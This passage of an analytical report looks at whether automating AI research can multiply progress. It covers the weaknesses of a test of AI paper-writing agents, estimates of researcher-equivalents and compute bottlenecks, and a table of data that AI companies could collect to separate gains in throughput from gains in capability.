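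Repeated attempts might also have done better. If an agent succeeded once in 20 projects, 60 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one good paper, for at most $180,000 in model credits plus the cost of experiments. Someone would then have to find it among the bad ones. The agents' own review system rejected every draft, but all the drafts were poor, so nobody knows whether it would accept a good one.

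The grading had weaknesses too. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The graders had spent months on their research, and no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days for comparison. Some of the researchers who ran the test were known for doubting that AI would soon start to improve itself without human help.

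Those doubts don't fully explain the results, since some results favoured AI. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors. The models tested are no longer the best available, but the contrast between their excellent engineering and poor decisions fits the companies' own evidence that people still choose the goals.

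### The equivalent of millions of researchers

GovAI's claim that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers is plausible if it refers only to the amount of AI work. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents run day and night, they work as many hours as 126,000 people working 40 hours a week. Greenblatt's example company, which runs 20,000 AI copies at 50 times human speed, has the throughput of a million researchers.

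But Greenblatt assumes that each copy is nearly as good as the best human researchers. Anthropic's agents work far more hours than the thousands of people now working on frontier AI could, yet METR estimates that the acceleration is only about twofold, so most of those hours must accomplish less than an hour of a researcher's time. Agents cannot yet do the whole job, and GovAI's millions depend on a gain in capability that would let them.

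Even with such an agent, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress only about 16 to 63 times faster, assuming a parallelisation penalty of 0.4 to 0.6. A shortage of chips for experiments could reduce that to about five times faster, if labour and compute were as hard to substitute for each other as they appear to be in manufacturing. GovAI recognises that diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks would slow the loop, but thinks the loop might overcome them.

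AI companies already seem to have more ideas than they can test. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power used for training experiments on them fell by 59% in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Some of those experiments may have had little value, but OpenAI did not run out of things to try. Millions of extra researchers would have to compete for the same hardware unless they could choose much better experiments.

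### What would separate the gains

AI companies could collect most of the missing data without inventing new methods.

| Data | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Results from many copies of an old model and one copy of a new one, with equal compute | How far throughput can replace capability |
| Compute needed to complete the same research task to the same standard, year by year | Efficiency |
| Success on whole projects with budgets of $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 | Whether more AI work still helps |
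| The reason for each human intervention | Whether agents lack information, technical skill or judgement |
| Ratings for each of Anthropic's 378 kinds of task | Which tasks still depend on people |
| Spending on staff, AI labour and experiments | Which of them is scarce |

GovAI wants companies to report how they divide their research spending and whether they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. A rise in the use of AI for such decisions would be better evidence of improving judgement than a rise in the amount of code, provided the company also recorded how the decisions turned out.

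A company could learn the most by randomly assigning its research teams either last year's model or the current one, then varying how much compute each team's agents could use. If teams with the old model and ten times the compute did as well as teams with the new one, extra throughput would have made up for the difference in capability. If they produced more code but no better results, the extra throughput would not have made up for it. The company would have to let the teams work for months and judge them on what they discovered, since the amount of code they wrote could be misleading.
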